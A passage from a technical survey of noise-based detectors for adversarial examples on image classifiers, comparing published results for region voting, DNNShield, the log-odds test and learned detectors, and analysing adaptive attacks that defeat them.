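To choose $r$, they increased it in steps of 0.01 until voting became less accurate than the ordinary network on 5,000 clean validation images, then used the previous value. This gave $r = 0.3$ for MNIST and $r = 0.02$ for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10. Uniform noise with $r = 0.02$ has a standard deviation of about 0.012, close to the 0.01 that Yu and colleagues chose for a different CIFAR-10 network.

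Cao and Gong tested 13 attacks, all made against the ordinary network. For most attacks, they started from 100 correctly classified images and aimed each one at all nine wrong classes. The targeted C&W attack that minimises $L_2$ distance succeeded every time against the ordinary network, but against the vote it succeeded 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. An attack that changes only a few pixels by a large amount still succeeded 53% of the time on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10.

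A targeted attack fails whenever the vote goes to any class other than the target, including another wrong one, so these low success rates do not mean that voting nearly always restored the true label. When Cao and Gong counted an attack as successful if any of the nine attempts on an image produced a wrong label, the C&W attack succeeded on 19% of the 100 MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. The targeted success rate of 0.2% on MNIST amounts to about two of 900 attempts, so for most of those 19 images the vote must have chosen a wrong class other than the target.

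A defender could turn the vote into a detector by rejecting any input whose winning label differs from the ordinary network's. This would be less sensitive than counting label changes with a low threshold. An adversarial example with a flip rate of 30% keeps its wrong label in the vote, but the 20-copy test in the table would flag it 76% of the time. For examples made with a high C&W confidence setting, the wrong label can win the vote outright.

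### Measuring the change in probabilities

A label change is all or nothing, so a single noisy copy provides little information. The first check in Yu and colleagues' detector, which they call C1, uses the full set of class probabilities instead. If $h(x)$ is the list of probabilities for an input, C1 calculates

$$\Delta = \|h(x)-h(x+\eta)\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute changes across all classes, and rejects the input if $\Delta$ is too large. The value runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when all the probability moves to classes that had none. If noise lowers a two-class classifier's confidence from 99% to 60%, the label stays the same but $\Delta$ is 0.78. C1 can therefore register a shift towards another class before the label changes.

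C1 is much less sensitive to changes among very confident predictions, because a large shift in the logits can barely change the probabilities. If noise halves a logit lead from 20 to 10, the losing class still has a probability of about 0.00005, and $\Delta$ is about 0.0001.

Yu and colleagues tested C1 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their attacker did not know about the detector and tried to reproduce the clean image's probabilities with those of the true class and the target class swapped. They chose this goal because pushing the target's probability to one would have made $\Delta$ larger and the attack easier to detect. Throughout the attack, $\Delta$ stayed well above its usual value for clean images, and they concluded that C1 could "perfectly separate" the two groups. Their plot supports a weaker claim, because it shows only the median and the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile,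 which leaves out 60% of the images, including all those most likely to overlap.

Yu and colleagues also report detection rates against attackers unaware of the defence, but only for C1 combined with a second check. At a false positive rate of 5%, and with no pixel value changed by more than 0.03, the combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of C&W examples. When the limit was 0.1, the rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%. "C&W" here means the C&W loss used within a fixed limit on pixel changes, so a higher limit lets the attack push the image deeper into the wrong class. They showed that C1 alone fails against an attacker who includes random noise in the optimisation.

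### Noise inside the network

In *HASI*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) disturbed the network's calculations instead of the image. *DNNShield* (2022), from the same group, describes a later version of the defence. The two papers give the same detection rates for the same attacks, so they count as one result.

The detector first runs the network normally and measures its confidence by how many standard deviations the largest logit is above the average logit. It then runs the network again with some of the weights (the numbers learned in training) removed, and calculates the same sum of absolute probability changes as C1. The more confident the first prediction, the more weights the detector may remove. The exact share of weights removed is random and differs between the network's filters, which makes the removal harder for an attacker to predict.

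Samavatian and colleagues remove the smallest weights in each filter first. When they removed weights entirely at random, this sometimes removed large, important ones, and the detector flagged more than 90% of clean images.

Scaling the disturbance to the network's confidence separates adversarial examples from clean images better than using one noise level for every image. An adversarial example that the network classifies confidently needs a strong disturbance before its probabilities change much, but the same disturbance also changes the predictions for clean images that the network was unsure about. In the HASI experiments, weak noise inside the network barely affected either group, and strong noise affected both. In a related test with VGG16, fixed noise strong enough to catch most adversarial examples also flagged about 80% of clean images, while noise scaled to confidence had a high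 detection rate and few false alarms.

Samavatian and colleagues tested 14 settings of two attacks on ImageNet: C&W and EAD, a related attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They report average detection rates of 86% for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50, both with a false positive rate of 6%. However, the rates they list for the 14 settings average about 90% for VGG16 and 94% for ResNet50, and the papers do not explain the difference.

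DNNShield's advantage over older methods was greatest for confident attacks. On VGG16, it detected 84% of examples made by C&W with $\kappa = 70$ and the next most likely class as the target. Feature squeezing, which simplifies the image in several ways and compares the predictions, detected 6%.

Samavatian and colleagues also designed an attack against their own detector. The attack aims to give the adversarial image the same class probabilities as a randomly chosen clean image from the target class, so that the adversarial image might respond to the disturbance as a clean one does. At the strongest setting, detection fell to 81% on VGG16 and 39% on ResNet50. However, the changes to the images were clearly visible at that setting, and only 58% and 31% of the attempts, respectively, fooled even the undefended networks.

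This attack makes the adversarial image's probabilities match the clean image's before the disturbance, but the detector responds to how the probabilities change afterwards. An attack that averages over the noise would target that change directly. Samavatian and colleagues tried one, but it found no successful examples, which they attribute to the varying noise. This failure is weak evidence that the detector is secure, because a better-designed attack might still succeed.

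### When noise restores the true label

Detection only requires noise to change the network's output, but restoring the true label requires the network to predict the correct class for the noisy image. Experiments disagree about how often that happens. Dziedzic and Krishnan recovered 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, however, the networks did not generally predict the true class.

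Both groups used PGD, so the main difference is probably where the attacks stopped. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned it for minimum distance, whereas Roth and colleagues gave it a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, that budget allowed an $L_2$ change about nine times as large as the 0.19 average that Cao and Gong measured for their targeted C&W attack. Knowing that an attack used PGD is therefore not enough to tell whether noise can undo it.

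Cao and Gong's results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. They compared three targeted attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value:

| Attack | Average largest change (ordinary network) | Success against ordinary network | Success against vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, $L_\infty$ version | 0.007 | 100% | 2.7% |
| Many small gradient steps | 0.008 | 100% | 29% |
| One large gradient step | 0.024 | 72% | 50% |

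The attacks that made larger changes did better against the vote. Cao and Gong suggest this is because the larger changes moved examples further from the boundary. Distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first two attacks made changes of almost the same size but had very different success rates.

Restoring a label after a minimum-distance attack seems to depend mostly on the size of the disturbance, whether or not it is random. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared Gaussian and uniform noise with three non-random methods (reducing the number of colours and two forms of compression). All five restored about the same share of labels, and each worked best when it changed the image by about the same $L_2$ distance.

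Samavatian and colleagues found a similar limit when they rebuilt several earlier defences, most of which make the network's arithmetic less precise or randomly remove parts of the network. These defences restored the original label for many low-confidence adversarial examples, but most restored fewer than 20% as the attacks became more confident. Detection rates were higher, because a change to any other label counts as a detection, but they fell below 50% for the most confident examples. Samavatian and colleagues therefore designed DNNShield to detect attacks rather than recover the original label.

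### False alarms on difficult clean images

A clean image can be close to a boundary because it is ambiguous, badly lit or unlike the training data. Samavatian and colleagues ran 1,000 clean ImageNet images through the disturbed network eight times each, and the images with low initial confidence were sensitive to strong noise. The classifier is also more likely to get these images wrong, so an alarm may be a useful warning that the prediction could be wrong, but it is not evidence of an attack.

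The false positive rates in these experiments would produce many false alarms. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs, of which 100 were adversarial, a detector with DNNShield's reported rates would catch about 87 attacks and flag 594 clean images, so only about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

A threshold set on clean photographs will also cause more false alarms on noisy ones, even where the classifier is still correct. Suppose a photograph is 0.3 from a flat boundary and the test uses $\sigma = 0.1$, which gives a flip rate of 0.13%. If the camera adds noise of the same strength, the photograph keeps its correct label almost every time, but its distance from the boundary varies from shot to shot. About one shot in six is closer than 0.2 and has a flip rate above 2.3%. About one in 44 is closer than 0.1 and has a flip rate above 16%.

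In *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021), Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti measured this kind of confusion in other detectors. They added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value of MNIST images, which raised the classifier's error rate only from 2.2% to 2.3%. They then calculated how often each detector rated a randomly chosen noisy image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that ignores harmless noise should do so about 50% of the time. The figures were 61% and 72% for two detectors, and 52% for both a third detector and their own method.

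All four use neural networks that reconstruct the image, so the result is only indirect evidence about the noise test. It does show that a detector can flag harmless noise that barely affects the classifier. Kalaria and colleagues add that most detection papers do not report results for randomly perturbed images. A defender who expects grainy or blurred images can include them in the clean data used to set the threshold, but if this raises the threshold, more adversarial examples will also get through.

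### The cost of repeated classification

Counting label changes takes $n+1$ runs of the classifier for every input, and Cao and Gong's vote takes 1,000. The copies are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, but the total computation still grows with $n$. C1 needs less computation because it gets a graded measurement from each copy. Yu and colleagues report that C1 takes an average of 0.074 seconds on a clean ImageNet image, compared with about five seconds for their full detector.

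Stopping early saves only a modest number of copies, because most inputs are clean and clean inputs take longer to settle. With a threshold of five changes in 20 copies, a clean image whose label never changes needs 16 copies before five changes become impossible. An adversarial example with a flip rate of 46% triggers the alarm after about 11 copies on average.

DNNShield saves more computation by also accepting inputs early. If the first disturbed run changes the probabilities very little or very much, it accepts or rejects the input immediately. Otherwise, it averages the results of further runs, up to a maximum of four or eight, and accepts the input if the average is still inconclusive. One disturbed run was enough for more than 80% of clean images.

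The method took 15 to 25 times as long as ordinary classification on a graphics processor, mainly because generating the random numbers was slow. On hardware that Samavatian and colleagues designed for the method, it took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

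## The log-odds test

Yu and colleagues' C1 measures how much the class probabilities change under noise, but not which class gains. The test in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth et al., 2019) measures each class's gain separately. It checks whether the logits drift consistently in one direction, which can happen even if no noisy copy changes its label.

### The statistic

Let $y$ be the label the classifier gives to $x$, and let $i$ be any other class. The log-odds of $i$ against $y$ are $Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y$, which is negative because $y$ has the largest logit. Noise changes the log-odds by

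$$g_{y,i}(x,\eta) = \left[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\right] - \left[Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\right].$$

A positive value means that class $i$ has gained on the predicted class.

These gains are hard to compare in their raw form. Noise makes a classifier less certain, so the other classes usually gain a little on clean images too, and some pairs of classes are much more easily disturbed than others. For each pair, Roth and colleagues therefore calculate the mean $\mu_{y,i}$ and standard deviation $\rho_{y,i}$ of the gain over clean training images of class $y$ and many draws of noise. The test statistic is the average gain for the input in question, standardised with these two numbers:

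$$T_{y,i}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[g_{y,i}(x,\eta)\right] - \mu_{y,i}}{\rho_{y,i}}.$$

The test flags the input if $T_{y,i}(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,i}$ for at least one class $i$.

Each ordered pair of classes has its own mean, spread and threshold, which makes 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Since a comparison with any one class can trigger an alarm, each threshold has to be set for a lower false positive rate than the defender wants overall. Nine independent comparisons with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag 8.6% of clean images.

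The thresholds can't come from a table of the normal distribution. The spread $\rho_{y,i}$ includes the scatter between single noise draws, and averaging over many copies removes most of that scatter, so $T$ varies less between clean images than an ordinary standardised score would. Roth and colleagues instead chose the thresholds that gave the highest detection rate on held-out images with a false positive rate below 1%. They call the test "completely attack agnostic". That is true of the statistic, but the held-out images included adversarial examples, so the thresholds in the experiments depended on a particular attack.

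### An example with three classes

The logits in this table are invented. The classifier labels both images "dog". The first is an image of a cat that an attacker has altered, and the second is a clean image of a dog.

| Image | Class | Logit | Average logit with noise | Gain on "dog" | Usual gain on clean dogs (mean, spread) | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cat | dog | 9.0 | 7.2 | – | – | – |
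| Altered cat | cat | 6.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Altered cat | frog | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6, 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Clean dog | dog | 9.0 | 8.0 | – | – | – |
| Clean dog | cat | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clean dog | frog | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6, 1.0 | −0.1 |

Adding noise to the altered cat raises the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" from −3.0 to −0.8, a gain of 2.2. That is 1.6 more than the usual gain for a picture of a dog, a difference of 3.2 times the spread. If both thresholds are 1.5, the test flags this image and passes the clean dog.

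"Dog" still leads by 0.8 on average in the noisy copies of the altered cat picture, so a test based on label changes might count few. Without standardisation, the log-odds test would wrongly choose "frog", which gains slightly more than "cat" but gains nearly as much when noise is added to ordinary pictures of dogs.

### Why the drift points back to the true class

The explanation starts from the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. The last layer holds a list of weights $w_i$ of the same length for each class, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the logit, $Z(x)_i = w_i\cdot\phi(x)$. The log-odds between two classes are therefore

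$$Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y = (w_i - w_y)\cdot\phi(x).$$

Suppose the true class is $c$ and the attacker wants class $t$. Only movement of the features along $w_t - w_c$ changes the log-odds between these classes, so an attacker who could set the features directly would move them along this line. A real attacker controls only the pixels, but Roth and colleagues show that gradient attacks move the features in approximately the same way. While the network is still confident in the true class, the gradient of a targeted attack's loss with respect to the features lies along this line, and backpropagation converts it into changes to the pixels.

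Their measurements on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network fit this account. An adversarial change moved the features much further than random noise of about the same length did, and far more of that movement was along the difference between the two classes' weights.

It is less certain why noise should reverse the movement. Roth and colleagues conjecture that the attack overfits to the exact image, so its pixel changes push the features towards the wrong class only in combination with the original pixel values. Noise disturbs this combination, and the features move part of the way back along the same line, towards the true class. The adversarial cone is the same effect seen in pixel space. Their experiments support the conjecture, since noise moved the features of adversarial images towards the true class more than it moved the features of clean images towards any other class. This evidence covers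 only the attacks they ran. The algebra shows which direction an attack should take, but it does not prove that every successful attack must be fragile under noise.

The test also works only if the network is non-linear. As in Dziedzic and Krishnan's expansion, the gradient's effect averages out over the noise, leaving only the effect of curvature. If the logits were a linear function of the pixels, the test would detect nothing, even in an image just past a boundary. The statistic depends on how the log-odds curve around the input, whereas the flip rate also depends on the distance to the boundary, so the test can detect PGD examples that are slightly farther from the boundary than clean images.

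### Proposing a corrected label

The same numbers suggest what the label should have been. If the test flags an input, the simplest correction is to return the class that exceeds its threshold by the most:

$$\arg\max_{i\neq y}\left(T_{y,i}(x) - \tau_{y,i}\right).$$

For the altered cat, the margins are 1.7 for "cat" and −0.7 for "frog", so the corrected label is "cat". An unflagged input keeps its original label. The rule always changes a flagged image's label, so every false alarm on a correctly classified image makes its label wrong.

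Sometimes several classes are far above their thresholds at once. To choose among them, Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for each predicted class. It takes all the standardised gains as input and predicts the most likely true class. They trained these classifiers on PGD examples, so the correction depends on an attack even more directly than the thresholds do. All the corrected accuracies below come from this version of the correction.

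### Detection rates and corrected accuracy

The main experiments used PGD with the fixed budgets given earlier, and the attacker did not take the test into account. Roth and colleagues calculated the accuracies before and after correction only for CIFAR-10.

| Network | False positive rate | Detection rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.2% → 96.0% | 2.6% → 92.7% |
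| 7-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.8% → 93.6% | 3.9% → 89.5% |
| 4-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 93.8% | 73.5% → 71.0% | 14.5% → 67.6% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1.9% | 99.6% | – | – |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.8% | 99.8% | – | – |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.3% | 99.9% | – | – |

The detector behind these results used uniform and Bernoulli (two-valued) noise as well as Gaussian noise. It made 256 noisy copies for each combination of noise type and strength, and took a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues, who later examined the released code, describe a default setting with ten noise sources, which runs the network thousands of times for one image. Roth and colleagues report that using fewer copies and only the best combination made the detector about ten times faster without a large drop in performance.

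The detection rate was nearly constant from 10 PGD steps to 1,000. When Roth and colleagues weakened the attack, either by lowering the budget or by keeping each pixel's change only with a certain probability, it fooled the network less often and the test also caught it less often. The reverse happens with a detector that counts label changes, where deeper examples are harder to catch.

Minimum-distance attacks were accordingly harder to catch. For the $L_2$ version of C&W on the seven-layer network, with thresholds that allowed up to 5% false positives, the test detected 91.6% of adversarial examples and flagged 4.8% of clean images. Correction brought accuracy on the C&W examples to 77.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 89.7%. At least 13% of the C&W examples were therefore detected but still given a wrong label. An $L_2$ version of PGD was easier to catch. The test detected 96.1%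 of its examples with 1.0% false positives, and corrected accuracy was 92.9%.

### Comparison with feature squeezing

Roth and colleagues compared their results with those of *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). The version of feature squeezing in this comparison reduces the number of colours, smooths the image in two ways, and measures the change in class probabilities as C1 does. On CIFAR-10 it detected 55% of examples from the basic iterative method (essentially an older name for PGD), with 4.9% false positives. On ImageNet the rates were 64% and 8.3%. The log-odds test's detection rates of 99.1% and 99.8%, with under 1% false positives, look far better. Feature squeezing did better on $L_2$ C&W examples, detecting 100% on CIFAR-10.

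The comparison is between papers with different experimental setups. Xu and colleagues used other networks (DenseNet and MobileNet), and after splitting their data for tuning and testing, they had only about 40 iterative examples from CIFAR-10 to test on, so the 55% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Their iterative attack also changed each pixel by at most 0.008 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of Roth and colleagues' limit, and by at most 0.004 on ImageNet, about half of their limit. The log-odds test does worse against weaker attacks, so its advantage might be smaller at those limits. The gap on CIFAR-10 is too large for sampling error to explain, but neither group tested both detectors on the same images.

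The results are similar for restoring the label. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the best single smoothing filter raised accuracy to 56% on the iterative examples and 83–87% on $L_2$ C&W examples, while accuracy on clean images was 89%. The log-odds correction was much more accurate on PGD examples and somewhat less accurate on C&W examples.

### Results on other networks and images

An independent rerun was much less favourable. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) ran Roth and colleagues' released code with its default settings, as one of several rivals to a new detector:

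| Data and attack (VGG16 networks) | Detected at 1% false positives | at 5% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 5.9% | 81.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 59.1% | 83.9% | 90.1% |
| 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, PGD | 1.0% | 5.4% | 12.1% |
| 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, C&W | 18.5% | 39.8% | 56.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the test still ranked most PGD examples above most clean images, but a few per cent of the clean images scored as high as the adversarial ones. A defender who could tolerate only 1% false positives would therefore have caught almost no PGD examples. On the ImageNet subset, the test detected PGD examples about as well as flagging images at random would.

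The PGD budget on CIFAR-10 was almost the same as Roth and colleagues', so attack strength does not explain the difference there. The default noise levels may have suited these networks badly, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Even so, the result means that near-perfect figures for one network do not carry over to another without retuning, and may not carry over even with it.

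*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports better results with a simpler rule on medical images. Its classifiers have only two classes, such as healthy and diseased, so noise can favour only one other class, which becomes the corrected label. The method adds weak Gaussian noise and flags an image if the network's output shifts by more than two standard deviations of the shifts seen on clean images. Setting this threshold requires no adversarial examples. Across three networks, three kinds of scan and four standard attacks, the method detected 94.8% of attacked images on average, with 3.0% false positives. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for a one-step attack on photographs of the retina.

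### An attack averaged over 100 noisy copies

Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on their own detector. At each step of PGD, the attacker makes 100 copies of the current image, adds a separate draw of the detector's type of noise to each, and moves the image's pixels in the direction that raises the average loss over the copies.

The attack was more effective than ordinary PGD. On the wide ResNet, the detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives, and corrected accuracy on attacked images fell to 56.0%. The detection rate was 75.5% on the seven-layer network, with 2.8% false positives, and 81.3% on the four-layer network, with 4.1% false positives. Corrected accuracy was between 56% and 57% on both.

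Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew of the defence "cannot evade our detector". They had reasons to think the attack they used was strong. Carlini and Wagner had used the same method to reduce the detection rate of Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector to about 2%. Roth and colleagues had also tried other attacks, including one that followed gradients through the statistical test, but averaging over noise worked best. Their detection rate of 71.4% looks high compared with 2% for dropout, as does their accuracy of 56.0% compared with 2.8% for the undefended wide ResNet under the same attack.

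Even at face value, the results support a more modest conclusion, because the detector missed 28.6% of the attacked images. The detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4% even though the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. At the stricter original setting, the detection rate would have been lower still. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs with 100 adversarial examples, about five in six alarms would be genuine at the original rates, compared with about one in seven at the later rates.

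The comparison with adversarial training, which adds PGD examples with their correct labels to the training data, also changes when the attack takes the log-odds test into account. Roth and colleagues report 55.2% accuracy under PGD for an adversarially trained wide ResNet, compared with 92.7% for their correction. But the first figure comes from an attack on the whole defence, while the second comes from an attack on the classifier alone, which ignores the test. When the attack includes the test, the corrected accuracy is 56.0%, practically the same as with adversarial training. The correction still has higher clean accuracy, at 91.7% compared with 87.3%.

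A failed attack does not show that a defence is robust unless the attack targeted everything the defence measures. Tramèr and colleagues later explained that this attack left the model abnormally confident in its classification of the images, which also raises the test statistic.

### A detector that learns from the logits

In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (July 2019), Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran replaced the fixed statistic with a small neural network that classifies an image as adversarial or not. For a ten-class problem, the network takes 20 inputs: the image's ten logits and the average of each logit over 256 noisy copies. It has two hidden layers of 100 units each. They argue that a network of this form could reproduce the log-odds test exactly, so a trained one should do at least as well and might also detect irregularities other than a drift towards the true class.

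They tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56. The attack had a budget of about 3% of the pixel range and used the C&W loss, which rewarded increasing the target class's logit lead over the next-highest class, up to 50. They trained the learned detector on 800 images and adversarial versions made with the same attack, so it was tested on the kind of adversarial example it was trained on. The noise levels below assume pixel values from 0 to 1, so they are half those in the paper, which uses −1 to 1.

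| Noise level $\sigma$ | Log-odds test, detection at 1% false positives | Learned detector, detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 38.2% | 97.8% |
| 0.05 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 98.1% |

The large gain is at the lowest noise level. There the noisy logits barely differ from the clean ones, so the log-odds test has little difference to measure. The learned detector can still use the clean logits themselves, and an attack that requires a lead of 50 probably makes them unusual.

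The log-odds test's result at the highest noise level needs a similar explanation. With $\sigma = 5$, more than 90% of pixel values end up fully dark or fully bright. Almost nothing of the picture survives, so the average noisy logits must be nearly the same for every image. The change in log-odds then mostly reflects how far the predicted class led before noise was added, which makes the test a check for overconfident predictions. Comparing it with a detector that uses only the clean logits would show how much of the 97–98% at either extreme depends on noise.

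## Attacks that move inputs deeper into the wrong class

An attacker who knows about the noise test can pass it by continuing to change the image after its label has changed, because a wrong label is as stable under noise as a correct one if the image is far enough from a flat boundary. Whether this is practical depends on how much further the image has to move and whether the attacker's limit on changes to the image allows it.

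### What the extra depth costs

Suppose a clean image lies at depth $m$ and the attacker moves it straight towards the nearest boundary. A change of $m$ brings the image to the boundary, and another $m$ puts it as deep in the wrong class as it was in the right one. The attacker therefore needs a change of $2m$ to match the clean image's stability, twice the smallest change that alters the label. This result does not depend on the noise level $\sigma$, because raising $\sigma$ makes the clean and adversarial images less stable by the same amount.

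Roth and colleagues measured a mean depth of 0.27 for clean CIFAR-10 images, so the attacker needs a change of about 0.54. Their limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a change with an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74, more than three times what the attacker needs.

Not all of that length moves the image towards the boundary, though. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel value, an attacker can move the image in direction $u$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u$. This maximum is 1.74 only if all the entries are the same size, and about 1.39 if they vary like draws from a bell curve. In the second case, the attacker could finish 1.12 past the boundary, about four times as far from it as the clean image, and a limit of just over 3/255 would be enough to match the clean image's distance. Even if only a tenth of the pixel values affected the decision, all equally, the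 full 8/255 would move the image 0.55, which is just enough to match that distance.

This arithmetic assumes that the 0.27 refers to pixel values from 0 to 1. Many networks rescale pixels to a wider range, which makes the measured distances larger. If the 0.27 was measured on a wider scale, the attack is easier than calculated here. With values from −1 to 1, for example, the mean depth would be 0.135 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the attacker would need a change of only 0.27. Two untargeted minimum-distance attacks needed average changes of 0.11 and 0.16 on Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 network, which uses the 0-to-1 scale, so 0.27 is unlikely to be an underestimate.

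The attacker only has to stay below the detector's threshold, which is easier than matching the clean image. Suppose the test uses $\sigma = 0.1$ and flags an image if at least five of its 20 noisy copies change label. An adversarial image with a flip rate of 10% is flagged only 4% of the time. If the boundary is flat, the image reaches that flip rate at a distance of 0.13 past the boundary, which requires a total change of 0.40 from the clean image.

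Curvature can make the attack more expensive. If the boundary bends away from the clean image and around the adversarial one, with average curvature $c$ in each case, the change needed to match the clean image's stability becomes approximately

$$2m + \sigma^2(d-1)\,c.$$

With the radius of 50 from the earlier example, the total is 1.15 at $\sigma = 0.1$, which is within the limit, but rises to 3.0 at $\sigma = 0.2$, which exceeds it. The stronger noise could help a defender only if clean images tolerate it and the boundary keeps its shape over that distance. The attacker can also look for a direction in which the wrong class occupies more space, instead of moving in a straight line.

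The flat-boundary estimate also assumes that the wrong class's region extends far enough, but in a real network the image might enter a third class before it reaches the required depth. The 0.27 figure is only an average. If a clean image is more than 0.87 from the boundary, even a perfectly efficient change of length 1.74 cannot produce an image as stable as the clean one.

### Raising the confidence setting

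The simplest way to move an input deeper into the wrong class is to raise $\kappa$, the confidence setting in the C&W attack. In a linear classifier, the target class's lead grows at a constant rate $g$ with distance past the boundary, so a lead of $\kappa$ corresponds to a depth of $\kappa/g$. If the true class leads by 10 logits on the clean image, an attack with $\kappa = 10$ ends as far from the boundary as the clean image, but on the other side. The attacker doesn't need to know $g$ and can raise $\kappa$ until the image passes the noise test.

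Cao and Gong tested this kind of attack against their own region vote. Because the vote has no usable gradient, they attacked the ordinary network with increasing values of $\kappa$ and ran the vote on the results. On MNIST, the targeted attack succeeded every time once $\kappa$ reached about 20, with an average change 70% larger than at $\kappa = 0$. On CIFAR-10, succeeding every time required about twice the change at $\kappa = 0$. That is close to the $2m$ estimate, although the vote is easier to fool than a test of stability, because the wrong class only has to win more copies than any other class.

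Using one value of $\kappa$ for every image makes some changes larger than necessary. Cao and Gong also tried values up to 40 on each image and kept the smallest change that fooled the vote. The targeted attack still succeeded every time. The average change was 2.65 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, which is 32% and 44% larger than the 2.01 and 0.18 for the ordinary network.

They object that many of the high-confidence MNIST images no longer look like the original digit, which would make the true success rate lower than 100%. The objection is fair for MNIST but hardly applies to CIFAR-10, where a change of length 0.26, spread evenly over an image, alters each pixel value by about 1.2/255.

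Cao and Gong designed another attack for the vote, which multiplies the change found by an attack at $\kappa = 0$. The best success rates were 64% on MNIST, with the change doubled, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with the change multiplied by 2.8. Larger multiples did worse because they pushed images out of the target class and into others. The attack extends the shortest line into the target class, and there is no reason to expect that line to stay inside the class for long. Their own high-confidence attack had already beaten the vote completely without increasing the change by a larger factor, yet they conclude that the vote can resist attackers who adapt to it.

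### Averaging the objective over noise

Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack, which averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at each step, is an example of a noise-averaged attack, also called expectation over transformation. Such an attack looks directly for an image whose wrong label survives noise, and it goes deeper even at $\kappa = 0$. The ordinary C&W loss at this setting is zero once the target class takes the lead, but the averaged loss is still positive there, because about half of the noisy copies fall back across the boundary. With a flat boundary and a lead that grows steadily with distance, the averaged loss at a depth of $t$ standard deviations is proportional to

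$$\varphi(t) - t\,\Phi(-t),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It falls from 0.40 at the boundary to 0.083 at one standard deviation, 0.0085 at two and 0.0004 at three. The attack therefore has a reason to continue until the image is roughly two or three standard deviations deep, where the flip rate is 2.3% or 0.1%.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, used a version of this attack to defeat region voting. They chose 19 random directions at right angles to one another and looked for the smallest change to an image that made the network mislabel both the changed image and the 19 points a fixed distance from it in those directions. Keeping the same 20 points throughout made the optimisation more stable. The table gives their results for 100 images from each collection, with distances converted to $L_2$ length on the 0-to-1 scale.

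| Images | Vote's accuracy, MNIST | Average change, MNIST | Vote's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | – | 93% | – |
| C&W at $\kappa = 0$ | 95% | 2.0 | 71% | 0.18 |
| Averaged over 20 points | 1% | 4.4 | 5% | 0.25 |

On CIFAR-10, an extra change of only 0.07 reduced the vote's accuracy from 71% to 5%. The flat-boundary model predicts a similar result. The 19 points were 1.74 from the image, so their positions in the direction of the boundary varied with a standard deviation of about 0.031. The largest of 19 such draws is typically 0.058, and the image has to be at least that deep in the wrong class for all 19 points to keep the wrong label. The vote's noise has a standard deviation of 0.012 in that direction, so very few of its copies would cross back.

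The same calculation fails on MNIST, where it predicts an extra 0.55 but the attack added 2.4. The most likely reason is that the boundary there wraps around the adversarial image, so moving sideways loses much of the depth. The close agreement on CIFAR-10 may be partly luck, because the comparison uses averages over images and the search for the smallest change was fairly coarse.

He and colleagues had similar results on 450 ImageNet photographs. Their attack reduced the vote's accuracy from 66% on clean images to 16%, with about twice the change that C&W needed at $\kappa = 0$. Even when the vote was combined with adversarial training, accuracy under attack was only 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The attack takes up to eight minutes per image and multiplies the attacker's work by 20, but their version of the vote multiplies the defender's work by 100.

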